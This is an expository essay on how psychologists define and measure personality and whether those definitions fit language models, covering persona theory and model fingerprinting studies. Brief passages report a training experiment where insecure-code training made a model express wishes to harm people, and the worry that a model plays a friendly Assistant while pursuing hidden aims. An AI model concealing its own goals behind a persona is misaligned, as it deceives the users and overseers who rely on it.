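# Psychological definitions of personality and whether they apply to artificial systems

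## How psychologists define personality

In psychology, personality is an individual's characteristic pattern of behaviour, and on wider definitions also of thought and feeling, or the structure inside the individual that produces the pattern. Psychologists have argued since the 1920s about what personality covers and how to measure it, and for some years many of them doubted that it explained much about what people do. These arguments were originally about humans, but biologists later applied the term to mice, chimpanzees and sea anemones, and computer scientists have applied it to language models, the text-producing systems behind AI chat assistants.

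If users describe one AI model as cautious and another as brash, they may only be reporting how a few conversations went. Before treating this as a statement about personality, a psychologist would want to know whether the cautious model stays cautious when the topic changes, whether other users also find it cautious, whether its caution goes along with anything else it does, and whether it will still be cautious next month. How much each of these matters depends on how one defines personality.

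### Inner organisation or visible pattern

Gordon Allport, the American psychologist whose 1937 textbook set much of the field's agenda, defined personality as "the dynamic organization within the individual of those psychophysical systems" that determine the person's "unique adjustments to his environment". "Psychophysical" means that the systems are bodily as well as mental, and "determine" means that personality, which Allport places inside the person, causes what the person does. Feist and Feist (2021) point out in *TOP*, their textbook on theories of personality, that Allport changed the ending in 1961, so that the systems determine "characteristic behavior and thought". The new ending keeps the causal claim but no longer implies that everything in a personality serves to adapt the person to their surroundings.

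In a 2004 textbook, David Funder defined personality as the ways in which a person typically thinks, feels and behaves, and included whatever processes in the mind produce them, even if nobody can observe those processes. Mayer (2007), in *Asserting the Definition of Personality*, lists Funder's definition alongside four others from textbooks, most of which also include something that underlies behaviour. Lawrence Pervin, Daniel Cervone and Oliver John, for instance, define personality as the characteristics that account for a person's consistent patterns of feeling, thinking and behaving.

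Definitions based on behaviour alone are easier to find in research on animals. *Which animals have personality?* (Adolphs and Xu, 2024) quotes one from the biological literature: "between-individual differences in behavior that persist through time". This definition doesn't mention the animal's internal processes, and by that standard a sea anemone can have a personality. Adolphs and Xu think the standard is too low. A limp or a tremor also differs stably between individuals, but nobody calls it personality, because neurology explains it well enough. Adolphs and Xu think we should infer personality only when behaviour is so complicated that we also need to infer emotion, attention and other psychological processes to explain it. They leave open how much psychology an animal must have to qualify.

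Bergner (2020) disputes two assumptions common in the literature on human personality. The first, held by Allport, is that "personality" refers to a causal entity underlying a person's behaviour. The second is that whoever studies personality studies the whole person, as in Dan McAdams's textbook, which describes the field as the scientific study of the whole person. The first assumption can be doubted because many ordinary words describe a pattern without naming its cause. A harsh winter is a winter with many cold days, and the harshness doesn't make the days cold. "Stingy" could likewise be a true description of how someone tends to act, with the causes lying in upbringing, habit or brain chemistry.

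Whether personality is a hidden cause of behavior affects how the concept applies to machines. Suppose engineers examine a cautious AI model and find no component that corresponds to caution, only a vast number of small influences that together produce careful answers. On Allport's definition, this would be a reason to doubt that the model has a personality, or at least that caution is part of it. If personality is not a hidden cause, the finding is irrelevant.

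### Why there is no agreed definition

Feist and Feist count Allport's definition of personality as the fiftieth, and Uher (2016) reports that more than 50 were in circulation by 1937. In *State of the art*, Hampson (1999) still considered personality impossible to define succinctly because it means different things to different personality psychologists.

Psychologists use the word "personality" for different things, and Jana Uher, who works on the philosophy of science behind psychology, blames ordinary language. "Personality" was an everyday word before it was a technical one, and researchers bring everyday habits of speech to it. People tend to assume that a word stands for a thing, which works for a face that anyone can see but misleads with an abstraction, which people have put together in thought and cannot point to. Many psychologists apply the word to experience; others add behaviour,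 some add physiology, and a few include physique, which most of their colleagues reject. Another group takes personality to be something that a community ascribes to its members.

Uher also criticises the field for circularity. In *Basic definitions in personality psychology* (2017), a comment on a proposal to unify the field, she objects that the proposal builds on vague and often circular definitions of its basic terms. For example, it is circular to say that Ana talks a lot at parties because she is extraverted if the only evidence that she is extraverted is that she talks a lot at parties. *Evolutionary and differential psychology* makes the same objection to the most popular trait model. It argues that psychologists add up behaviours to arrive at broad traits and then, although nothing can cause itself, use those traits to explain the same behaviours.

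The circularity objection is sound, but it applies only when someone uses a trait to explain behaviour. Calling Ana "extraverted" is not circular if the word summarises what she has done, or if it predicts what she will do next month, since the prediction could be wrong. A trait can also become a real explanation once there is evidence for it apart from the behaviour, such as a mechanism in the brain. By the same reasoning, "the model refused because it is cautious" explains nothing if the refusals are the only evidence of caution.

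John Mayer thinks the disagreement is exaggerated. He reads the five textbook definitions as versions of one idea, that personality is an organised system of parts that develops over time and is expressed in what a person does. He counts motives, emotions, mental models and the self among the parts. The problem, he argues, is that psychologists don't use their own definition, and that social psychology textbooks replace it with a narrower one, in which personality is only what makes people different from each other.

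Mayer is right that the definitions overlap, but his formula doesn't settle whether personality depends on differences between people. On his account, a lone survivor on an island still has a full personality, because the system of parts exists whether or not anyone is around for comparison. Uher defines personality as what is specific to an individual, which requires other individuals who are different.

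### Four demands

The definitions still have enough in common to yield a list of requirements for a personality, most of which follow from Uher's reasoning. One is uniqueness. A personality must distinguish its owner from others, because what every member of a group shows in the same way cannot be specific to any of them. Other people may be similar, as long as there is some difference to describe. Another requirement is persistence. The differences must recur in similar ways over at least some stretch of time, because a momentary difference can be an accident. If Ana talks more than Ben on Tuesday and less on Wednesday, neither day is evidence of what either of them is like.

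Eye colour and a limp meet both criteria, so Adolphs and Xu also require complexity. An individual's behaviour must vary with circumstances, and in a regular way particular to that individual. They treat this responsiveness as evidence that something psychological stands between a situation and what the animal does in it. An animal that did exactly the same thing in every setting would seem to them to have something more like a tremor than a personality.

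The remaining requirement, which comes from Allport's word "organization" and Mayer's "system", is that a person's traits form one organised whole rather than a collection of unrelated tendencies. Psychologists call this unity, coherence or integrity, where "integrity" means wholeness rather than moral uprightness.

Gian Vittorio Caprara, an Italian personality psychologist, combines complexity, continuity, unity and uniqueness in a single definition. He describes personality as a complexity of structures, processes and patterns of feeling, thought and behaviour that mediates between individuals and their environment and helps them adapt. He adds that people draw their own sense of identity and continuity from their personality, and convey a sense of unity and uniqueness to others through it. Willem Hofstee, a Dutch psychologist, gave observers a larger role and proposed defining personality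 by what people who know the person jointly judge. Caprara's distinction between what people sense in themselves and what others perceive in them is awkward to apply to a machine. Users can form an impression of a language model's unity and uniqueness, but it is much harder to determine whether the model has any sense of its own continuity, and its behaviour alone may not be enough to tell.

### Traits, states and situations

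Most research on personality is about traits. *You never narc alone!*, a paper on narcissism, quotes a widely used definition of a trait: "any distinguishable, relatively enduring way in which one individual differs from another". Talkativeness and punctuality are both traits in this sense. Hampson's definition is stronger, because it treats traits as relatively stable dispositions that give rise to characteristic behaviour. Extraversion, for example, gives rise to a preference for company. The disagreement over whether personality describes behaviour or causes it therefore applies to traits too, and readers have to check which kind of trait a writer means.

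A state is how strongly a trait shows in behaviour at one moment. A moderately talkative person, for example, can talk a lot at noon and be silent by four. Trait levels differ between people, and *You never narc alone!* reports the current understanding that a person's trait level is the set-point around which their states vary.

Behaviour also depends on the situation, including who else is in the room, what they have just asked and what is at stake. *Investigating the association between social interactions and personality states dynamics* describes two camps in psychology. One holds that a person acts similarly over time, which makes it worthwhile to describe people by traits. The other, called situationism, holds that behaviour depends mainly on the situation, and cites how much the same person's behaviour varies. Situationism gained force when Walter Mischel attacked the evidence for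 consistent behaviour in 1968. Nearly everyone accepts that both traits and situations matter.

### The Big Five and the dictionary

The Big Five, the trait model that most researchers use today, describes people on five dimensions: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and diligence), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (kindness and trust) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). Researchers derived these dimensions from dictionary words that describe people, rather than from a theory of the mind.

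This is based on the lexical hypothesis. People have always needed to tell each other whom to trust and whom to avoid, so, according to John and colleagues (2008), most socially important personality characteristics should have entered the language. A list of the words would then be a rough list of the traits. In 1936 Allport and his assistant Henry Odbert went through an unabridged English dictionary of some 400,000 entries and, according to *Trait Theories and Their Biological Basis*, found 17,953 words that describe personality or personal behaviour. They sorted these into groups, including 4,504 words for lasting traits (such as "zealous"), words for temporary states ("thrilled") and words that mainly express judgement ("swine"). Johnson (2023), in *Five Strong and Recurrent Personality Factors*, explains that Allport and Odbert proposed to keep the words that refer to real and stable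 tendencies to behave in some way.

More than four thousand words were still too many to work with, so researchers cut the list further and had people rate themselves or acquaintances on the remaining words. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds ratings that rise and fall together. If people rated as "talkative" also tend to be rated as "sociable" and "energetic", the method replaces the three words with one underlying dimension. In *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, Goldberg traces the idea from Francis Galton in the nineteenth century through Raymond Cattell to Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, who repeatedly found the same five factors in their 1961 analyses.

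The five-factor result recurs often enough that it is unlikely to be an accident, but it depends on which words researchers include. *On the Curious History of the Big Six* shows that early researchers tended to leave out words with moral content, which made it harder to identify a sixth factor. Adolphs and Xu add that the same ratings can be compressed into three dimensions or sixteen, depending on how much detail one wants to keep, and that no single set is the true one. Uher objects that the model records how people talk about each other, and that as of 2016 nobody had built a comparable one from observations of what people do. In *Personality ≠ Big Five traits ≠ Self-reports*, Rauthmann objects to the sentence "We assessed personality with the Big Five", which he finds nearly everywhere, though he is not hostile to the model itself. Researchers who write this have usually collected people's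 descriptions of themselves on five broad traits. He argues that personality also includes skills, values, attitudes and life stories, which the questionnaire leaves out.

The origin of trait categories in words matters for language models because they learn from large amounts of human writing. That writing contains both the trait vocabulary and people's habit of describing the same person as "talkative" and "sociable." A model could reproduce such habits when answering a questionnaire without behaving accordingly anywhere else.

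### Splitting behaviour into parts

Psychologists of all these persuasions can share one piece of arithmetic. It treats any single observation of behaviour as a sum:

behaviour = individual + situation + individual-by-situation + noise

The individual part is how far this person's average lies above or below everyone's average. The situation part is how far this situation shifts everyone up or down. The individual-by-situation part, or interaction, is how far this person's behavior in this situation differs from what the first two parts predict. Noise is whatever remains, such as the effect of a bad night's sleep or an observer's recording error.

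Take two people whose talkativeness an observer scores from 0 to 10 in three situations.

| | Dinner | Meeting | Phone call | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The overall average is 5. Ana's average is 2 above it and Ben's is 2 below. Dinner adds 1 to both people's scores, the meeting subtracts 1, and the phone call changes nothing. Ana's score at dinner is therefore 5 + 2 + 1 = 8. The other five scores also equal their sums exactly, so interaction and noise are both zero, which never happens with real people.

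To see how much each part matters, one compares variances. A variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The six scores lie 3, 1, 2, −1, −3 and −2 from 5; the squares add up to 28, and dividing by six gives a total variance of 4.67. The two personal averages each lie 2 from the mean, so the variance between individuals is 4. Situations supply the other 0.67. The intraclass correlation is the variance between individuals divided by the total variance:

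intraclass correlation = 4 / 4.67 ≈ 0.86

So 86 per cent of the variation in talkativeness comes from differences between Ana and Ben, and 14 per cent comes from variation within each of them. (A researcher who treats the two as a sample from a larger population would correct for chance, and the usual formula then gives 0.88.) A value near 1 means that behaviour depends heavily on who is acting, and a value near 0 means that it hardly depends on this at all.

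The intraclass correlation is useful but easy to over-interpret, because it describes the group being compared and not any one person in it. If Cara, who scores 7, 5 and 6, replaces Ben, the correlation drops to 0.27, although Ana's scores have not changed. If Ben stays but two of his scores are swapped, so that he gets 2 at dinner and 4 in the meeting, the correlation is 0.86 again, but Ana now talks more at dinner and Ben talks less. Variance that was due to situations is now due to the interaction between person and situation, and the intraclass correlation does not detect this change. Each person also has only one score in each situation, so it would take scores from several dinners to tell whether Ben is usually quiet at them or was just tired that evening.

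Ana and Ben are also unrealistically easy to tell apart. Ana's lowest talkativeness score is higher than Ben's highest, so one observation of each would rank them correctly. Uher warns that behaviour and physiology often vary much more within one individual than individuals' averages differ from each other. Personality can therefore be identified only through repeated observation.

The same comparison can be used to discover traits as well as check them. Adolphs and Xu describe an experiment in which Forkosh and colleagues filmed mice over several days in a rich enclosure and extracted 60 features of their behaviour. The researchers then searched for the combinations of features that differed most between mice relative to how much they varied within each mouse. They found four, which remained stable across developmental stages and social settings. They did this without a dictionary, which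 partly answers Uher's complaint, though only for mice. The method still does not test for complexity or integrity, so running speed alone could score very well on it.

### What a language model is

A language model takes in text and uses its weights, a very large set of numbers (billions in commonly used models), to compute how probable each possible next fragment is. In the first stage of training, the developer's software adjusts the weights until the model predicts human writing well. In later stages, it adjusts them again so that the model answers as a helpful assistant. The weights then normally stay the same until the developer releases a new version, and many people can hold separate conversations with the same weights at the same time.

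The prompt is the text the model responds to. It consists of the user's message, the conversation so far and often instructions from the developer or another company. Software usually picks the next fragment of text at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, then adds it to the text and repeats. The same weights and prompt can therefore produce different answers. A prompt can also include instructions to play a character, called a persona, such as a gruff ship's captain. When nobody asks for a persona, the model answers in its assistant character, the default manner and values it acquired in later training. When users call an AI model "cautious" or "brash", they are usually describing its assistant character.

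Researchers who write about personality in artificial systems have mostly narrowed the psychological definition to suit them. *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) starts from a definition that covers thinking, feeling and behaving, but keeps only behaviour, on the grounds that a machine's thoughts and feelings are hard to investigate. It still claims that personality exists in language models, on the evidence that a model's answers to different questions about the same trait tend to be consistent. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) is more cautious. It uses "personality" to mean only patterns in questionnaire answers, and explicitly does not attribute psychological traits in the human sense to the models.

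Rauthmann's objection applies to both, since a questionnaire measures only part of what the word covers, but the later paper at least states this restriction. The restriction also matters in practice. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), which simulates social networks with language models, reviews earlier work in which researchers instructed models to show a given level of a trait and then recovered that level with a questionnaire. It also reports that such measurements shift when the questions are reworded or reordered, or when the preceding conversation changes. A trait level that a questionnaire confirms at the start may therefore not last through a long exchange.

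In the sum for Ana and Ben, the prompt can replace the situation, and random sampling supplies some of the noise. It is less clear what should replace Ana. The weights are one candidate, but the same weights can produce both the default assistant and the ship's captain within a minute of each other, and in thousands of conversations at once.

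## Uniqueness: what counts as one individual

### The single case and the shared scale

Allport and his critics agreed that every person is unique, but they disagreed about whether psychology therefore needs special methods. Allport accepted that researchers can compare people on common traits such as dominance, but he regarded those traits as rough approximations. He thought a person really has a set of personal dispositions that grew out of that person's life and that nobody else has in quite the same form. For example, two people can get the same score for aggressiveness even though one fights with rivals at work and the other torments his family. Allport borrowed two terms from German philosophy to distinguish the methods, "nomothetic" for research that looks for general laws and "idiographic" for research that describes the particular case.

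In the 1960s Allport published the letters of an ageing woman he called Jenny, and asked 36 people to read them and describe her. They used 198 trait words, which he sorted into eight groups, such as "quarrelsome-suspicious" and "dramatic-intense". The readers did not need to compare Jenny with a population to describe her. But they used ordinary words that fit many other people, roughly as Allport's opponents would have predicted.

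Allport's opponents included Raymond Cattell, who used sixteen trait dimensions, and Hans Eysenck, a British psychologist who eventually settled on three. They held that everyone has a position on the same dimensions and only the combination of positions is unique. Eysenck thought a scientist could treat the unique individual simply as the point where a number of measured quantities meet. Cattell partly accommodated Allport's view by also measuring one person day after day to find which of that person's behaviours rise and fall together.

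A few dimensions are enough to tell people apart, because *n* dimensions with *k* levels each give *kⁿ* possible profiles.

| | 3 levels per dimension | 10 levels per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Eysenck's 3 dimensions | 27 | 1,000 |
| The Big Five | 243 | 100,000 |
| Cattell's 16 dimensions | 43 million | 10 quadrillion |

If each Big Five trait is scored at ten levels, the world's roughly eight billion people average about 80,000 per profile. Scoring Cattell's 16 dimensions the same way gives more than a million profiles for every person alive. People aren't spread evenly across these profiles, because most score near the middle and some traits go together. Questionnaires also can't reliably separate neighbouring levels. But each extra dimension multiplies the number of profiles, so a few more dimensions offset a lot of crowding.

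Cattell and Eysenck were right that shared dimensions can single people out. But I don't think this answers Allport's complaint that the dimensions may be the wrong ones for a given person. We could measure Jenny's suspiciousness more precisely and still not know what she was suspicious of.

### Candidates for the individual

Both sides assumed they knew whom they were describing. A human being has one body and one life, and remembers a good part of it. With a language model, it is less clear what counts as one individual, because the same weights serve many conversations at once and, unless the developer has added a memory feature, nothing carries over from one conversation to another.

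A model may give a curt answer in one conversation and a chatty answer in another. This is variation within one individual if the weights are the individual, but a difference between two individuals if each conversation counts as one. The intraclass correlation therefore depends on what counts as an individual, a choice psychologists never have to make about people.

The weights are the obvious candidate, since developers train them and they distinguish one model from another in engineering terms. Their twin would be an exact copy of the file, and companies routinely make these copies to serve more users. The weights cease to exist only when someone deletes the last copy, which may never happen to a model that anyone can download. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* quotes the AI researcher Murray Shanahan on a view of this kind, which places the self in the underlying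 model, an abstract mathematical entity. He adds that even on this view, each of the model's simultaneous instances is a separate candidate for selfhood.

The main objection to treating the weights as the individual is that they support too many characters. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a model as a simulator and the characters it produces as "simulacra". A model that has learned from novels, interviews and web forums can continue a conversation as almost anyone. They conclude that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own. On their view, users who coax a polite assistant into threats or abuse have found another character, even if they believe they have uncovered its real nature.

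Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing it picks an object and sticks to it, but a model need not settle on one and can simply produce answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the role works in the same way. At any point in a conversation, many characters are still compatible with what has gone before, and each new exchange rules some of them out.

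The argument is about models that have had only the first stage of training, which seriously limits it. Later training makes some characters far more likely than others before the user types anything. The game also goes differently if the model writes hidden notes before it answers, as many current assistants do, because it can record an object in them.

A second candidate is the model together with its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. The same weights could then be two individuals, such as a bank's help-desk clerk and a goblin in a video game. The clerk's twin would be another deployment with the same weights and instructions. The clerk would end when the bank rewrites the instructions or switches to another model. This definition matches how customers meet these systems, but it needs a rule about how much rewriting makes a new individual,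 since correcting a spelling mistake presumably doesn't.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation and its memory, not to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. He calls these entities "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", meaning that we can make sense of their behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to them, whether or not they have genuine minds. He compares them to the office workers in the television series *Severance*, who have one stream of memory at work and a separate one at home.

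Hardware is a poor candidate for the individual because different machines may process successive messages in the same conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains Chalmers's alternative with an online shopping cart. A customer can put a book in the cart on Monday and find it there on Friday, even though no particular computer has to hold the cart in between. A conversation can persist in the same way, as long as each machine receives the earlier text and the character stays consistent enough.

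On this view, the twin of a conversation is another conversation with the same text so far. A user can create one by copying a conversation, and if the user continues both, random sampling will soon make them diverge. Deleting a conversation ends it, but most conversations probably end because the user never comes back.

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who works on consciousness in animals and machines, doesn't accept that a thread makes a persisting conversation partner. He links the proposal to Derek Parfit's theory of personal identity, in which continuity of memory and character is what matters for survival, rather than the survival of one particular thing. He also points out that the machinery behind a user's AI "friend" may be producing millions of other characters for other users at once. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects instead that Chalmers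 concentrates on the mechanics and largely leaves out experience.

Neither objection matters much for personality, which psychologists can study without a theory of survival or consciousness. A more practical difficulty with counting each conversation as an individual is that most conversations are short. A single request for a soup recipe, for example, produces too little of the system's behaviour to show a lasting pattern, so no one could tell what most of these individuals were like.

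The remaining candidate for the individual is the character the model plays. The gruff ship's captain can appear in many conversations and on several companies' models, so he isn't tied to any one set of weights. His twin would be the same captain played by a different model, as when two actors play Hamlet. The captain disappears from a conversation when the user asks for something else, but anyone can bring him back by writing the same description.

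### The assistant as a character

Unlike the captain, the assistant character is what users get without asking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the role-play idea to this character in *The Persona Selection Model*. They write for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and acknowledge that the idea is not new. In their account, a model first learns to simulate all sorts of people and characters because this helps it predict text. Later training selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. They think it can be misleading to attribute beliefs and goals to the model, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as a reader attributes goals to a character in a novel.

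Some of the evidence for this theory comes from odd things that assistants say about themselves. One Claude model, running a vending-machine business, promised to deliver an order to a customer in person and claimed to be wearing a blue blazer. It is hard to see why any developer would train for this, but a model that borrows from human characters might well produce it. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the theory, describes human-like behaviour as the default, which developers don't have to work to instil.

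Training experiments are better evidence. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple requests, and it also began to express a desire to harm people. When they kept the same code but had the user ask for it to be insecure, the wider change did not occur. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would give each reply. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is probably malicious, while someone who writes them on request is only following instructions. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how assistant-like the current character is. The same direction existed before assistant training, when it seemed to represent helpful human characters.

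The theory has trouble explaining behaviour that suits no character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered that it was not, and then corrected itself. Marks and his co-authors attribute such cases to a model trying and failing to portray the Assistant. This may be right, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, because almost any answer fits if human-like behaviour counts as the character and everything else counts as a failed portrayal.

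They also leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. The model may only run the Assistant, or it may have aims of its own and play the Assistant to further them. People who worry about the second possibility often draw the model as a monster in a friendly mask. In that case, a personality test given to the Assistant would describe the character the model plays rather than the model itself.

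*The Artificial Self* emphasizes the system's own picture of what it is. A commenter on the paper lists several things a system could take itself to be, including the current context, the weights, the persona or the whole model family. This picture could affect the system's behaviour, but it can't settle which unit a researcher should count. Similarly, a person who sincerely believes he is Napoleon still has only his own personality.

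The most useful individual for personality research is probably the assistant character that a particular set of weights produces under a fixed system prompt. This character recurs in many conversations, so researchers can observe it repeatedly, and it can differ between models.

### How distinct models are

Whether one assistant differs from another can be tested. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five assistants: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each, trained a text classifier on 10,000 from each and tested it on the rest. The classifier identified the right assistant 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

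Some of the clues are trivial. ChatGPT (here GPT-4o) often used "certainly", and Claude often opened with phrases such as "according to the text". When the researchers put the words of each answer in random order, accuracy was still 88.9 per cent, so word choice alone is usually enough to identify the assistant. These habits are closer to an accent than to a personality. But accuracy also stayed above 91 per cent after another model had paraphrased the answers or translated them into Chinese, and it was 58.1 per cent for one-paragraph summaries of them. The assistants must therefore have differed somewhat in the content of their answers. A language model that compared the answers described ChatGPT's as detailed and Claude's as concise and direct, which at least resembles a description of character.

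Related models were harder to tell apart. The classifier's accuracy fell to 59.8 per cent on four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, where guessing would score 25 per cent. When Sun and colleagues took answers from a single model and varied only the method of random sampling, the classifier did little better than chance. We would expect this if the recognisable individual is the trained model rather than the particular run.

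They also did two experiments on whether the fingerprint comes from the original weights or from later training. First, they took two different models without assistant training, Llama and Gemma, and trained both on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. The classifier could tell them apart only 59.8 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Then they trained two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and the classifier separated them with 98.9 per cent accuracy. So most of the recognisable manner seems to come from the dialogues, and developers can pass it from one model to another. This suggests that users recognise the character more than the original weights. But the dialogues don't explain all of it, because models without any assistant training also had fingerprints, though weaker ones.

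The five assistants date from 2024, and their developers have since released newer ones. However, other studies also support the general result. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) reviews several that trace text to its source model, in some cases after paraphrase or translation.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, seem to report the opposite. They put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning practically the same. Answers from one model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.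 When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, "time is a river" dominated.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same request would normally be. Jiang and colleagues mention that random pairs of answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but only as a guide to the scale, since such pairs usually answer different requests. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one metaphor about a river and another about a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is real convergence, but less than the raw scores suggest.

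They confirmed the concentration for the time metaphor itself, with the river appearing in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers from 15 more recent models. Nobody knows whether people's answers would be more varied. People might also favour the river, which is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but did not use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

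The two sets of findings are compatible because they measure different things. A similarity score measures how much two answers have in common overall, while a classifier can rely on a few small, recurring differences. Similarly, any two people share about 99.9 per cent of their DNA, but a laboratory can usually tell whose blood is in a sample.

The arithmetic is like that of the trait profiles. Suppose one model uses a certain word in 60 per cent of its answers and another uses it in 40 per cent. Someone who guesses which model wrote an answer from that word alone will be right 60 per cent of the time. With 101 such words that vary independently, going with the majority of the 101 guesses will be right about 98 per cent of the time.

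In Sun and his co-authors' own data, the assistants' answers overlapped heavily, but the classifier could still identify which assistant wrote them. On a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1, answers to the same prompt scored 0.50 on average when they came from different assistants and 0.66 when they came from the same one. Different kinds of request don't explain the conflict either. Jiang and her co-authors took their requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. When Sun and his co-authors tested four smaller models on WildChat prompts, their classifier was still 95.7 per cent accurate.

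Language models are easy to tell apart by their manner, but much less so by their ideas. If nearly all of them compare time to a river, that habit doesn't make any one of them distinctive, just as walking on two legs isn't part of Ana's personality. The remaining differences count as traits only if they show up in behaviour beyond word choice and across different kinds of situations.

### Copies and identical twins

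Someone could object that software can't have a personality because it can be copied exactly. If a thousand copies of a model behave alike, none of them is unique, so none meets a definition of personality that requires uniqueness.

Comparing AI systems to human identical twins answers only part of the objection. Identical twins start life with almost exactly the same DNA, and many grow up in the same home, yet their scores on Big Five questionnaires correlate at only about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. A shared origin therefore doesn't rule out separate personalities. Nolan, in *Embracing A World Of Many AI Personalities*, calls Claude and Claude.gov, a version for American national security agencies, identical twins because they had the same basic training and slightly different later training. He offers no measurements, but the comparison is reasonable for sister models. It doesn't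 fit two copies of the same weights, which are more alike than any human twins.

People don't have exact copies, so we have to imagine one. Suppose Ana turns out to have a perfect double in another country, who talks as much as she does and is late for the same kinds of appointment. Ana would still seem to have a personality, and to have had one all along. She is still more talkative than Ben, and her friends can still predict what she will do, although she is not the only person like that.

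The objection fails because uniqueness requires only that a personality distinguish its owner from some others, not from everyone. If each Big Five trait were scored at ten levels, an average of about 80,000 people worldwide would share each profile, and no psychologist would say that they all lack personalities. Allport would insist that a closer look would reveal differences among them, and he was surely right about humans. But copies of a model given the same prompt may differ only because of random sampling.

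If those copies were the only things in the world that behaved, Uher's definition would leave them without personalities, since nothing would be specific to any of them. Mayer's would not, because his lone islander has a personality without anyone else for comparison. In practice there are many other models, and the copies differ from them as a group. The copies are most simply described as sharing one personality, as a thousand printed copies of a novel share one plot. A researcher who gives the same questionnaire to one model a thousand times has therefore measured one participant a thousand times, which can't show how models in general differ.

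## Self-reports, observers and recorded behaviour as evidence of personality

A psychologist can assess how conscientious Ana is by asking her, asking people who know her, or recording how often she misses a deadline. These methods produce self-reports, informant reports and behavioural data. Paulhus and Vazire, in *The Self-Report Method*, describe self-report as by far the most common, although critics have attacked it since the 1920s. Researchers who study language models have mostly also relied on self-report, giving the model a questionnaire about itself.

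The alternatives to self-reports also have problems. According to *Personality Data*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, informants see only some of a person's behaviour, have no access to private experience, and can be mistaken or biased. Records of behaviour are difficult and expensive to collect, and their meaning is often unclear even though they look objective. For example, Ana may miss a deadline because she is careless or because her manager gave her three jobs at once.

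### Hofstee's case for observers

In a series of papers between 1984 and 1994, Hofstee defended his proposal to define personality by the average judgement of a person's acquaintances. In his view, a person's own judgement is deficient even if it is perfectly honest, because it comes from only one judge. Every judge makes errors. One friend may remember a single bad week too vividly, and another may call people tidy too readily. If several friends rate the same person, errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. A self-rating has no other ratings to offset its errors, and asking the person again won't help if they repeat them.

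The language used to describe traits also causes problems. Hofstee (1990), in *The use of everyday personality language for scientific purposes*, points out that many trait terms are paradoxical in the first person. Someone who says "I am extremely modest" undermines the claim, but can say "Ana is extremely modest" without any paradox. He also finds it embarrassing for a science that trait words so often express praise or blame. This affects observers' reports too, since Ana's friends presumably want to speak well of her.

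The Spearman–Brown formula gives the benefit of adding judges:

reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the correlation between any two judges' ratings of the same group of people. Reliability is the share of the variation in the averaged ratings that comes from what the judges have in common. If four judges correlate at 0.30, the result is

4 × 0.30 / (1 + 3 × 0.30) = 1.20 / 1.90 ≈ 0.63

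The formula follows from how averaging affects variance. If judges' ratings correlate at 0.30, 30 per cent of the variance in one judge's ratings is common to all the judges, and the other 70 per cent is that judge's own error. Averaging four independent errors divides their variance by four, from 0.70 to 0.175, but leaves the common variance at 0.30. The common part is therefore 0.30 out of 0.475, or 63 per cent of the variance in the averaged ratings.

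| Number of judges | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability if judges correlate at 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Reliability if judges correlate at 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Most studies of people use only a few informants per person. Wiedenroth, Connelly and colleagues (2025) used two large samples, with 1,615 informants for 664 people and 1,434 for 478, or about two or three per person. If the ratings of three informants correlate with each other at 0.30, their average has a reliability of only 0.56.

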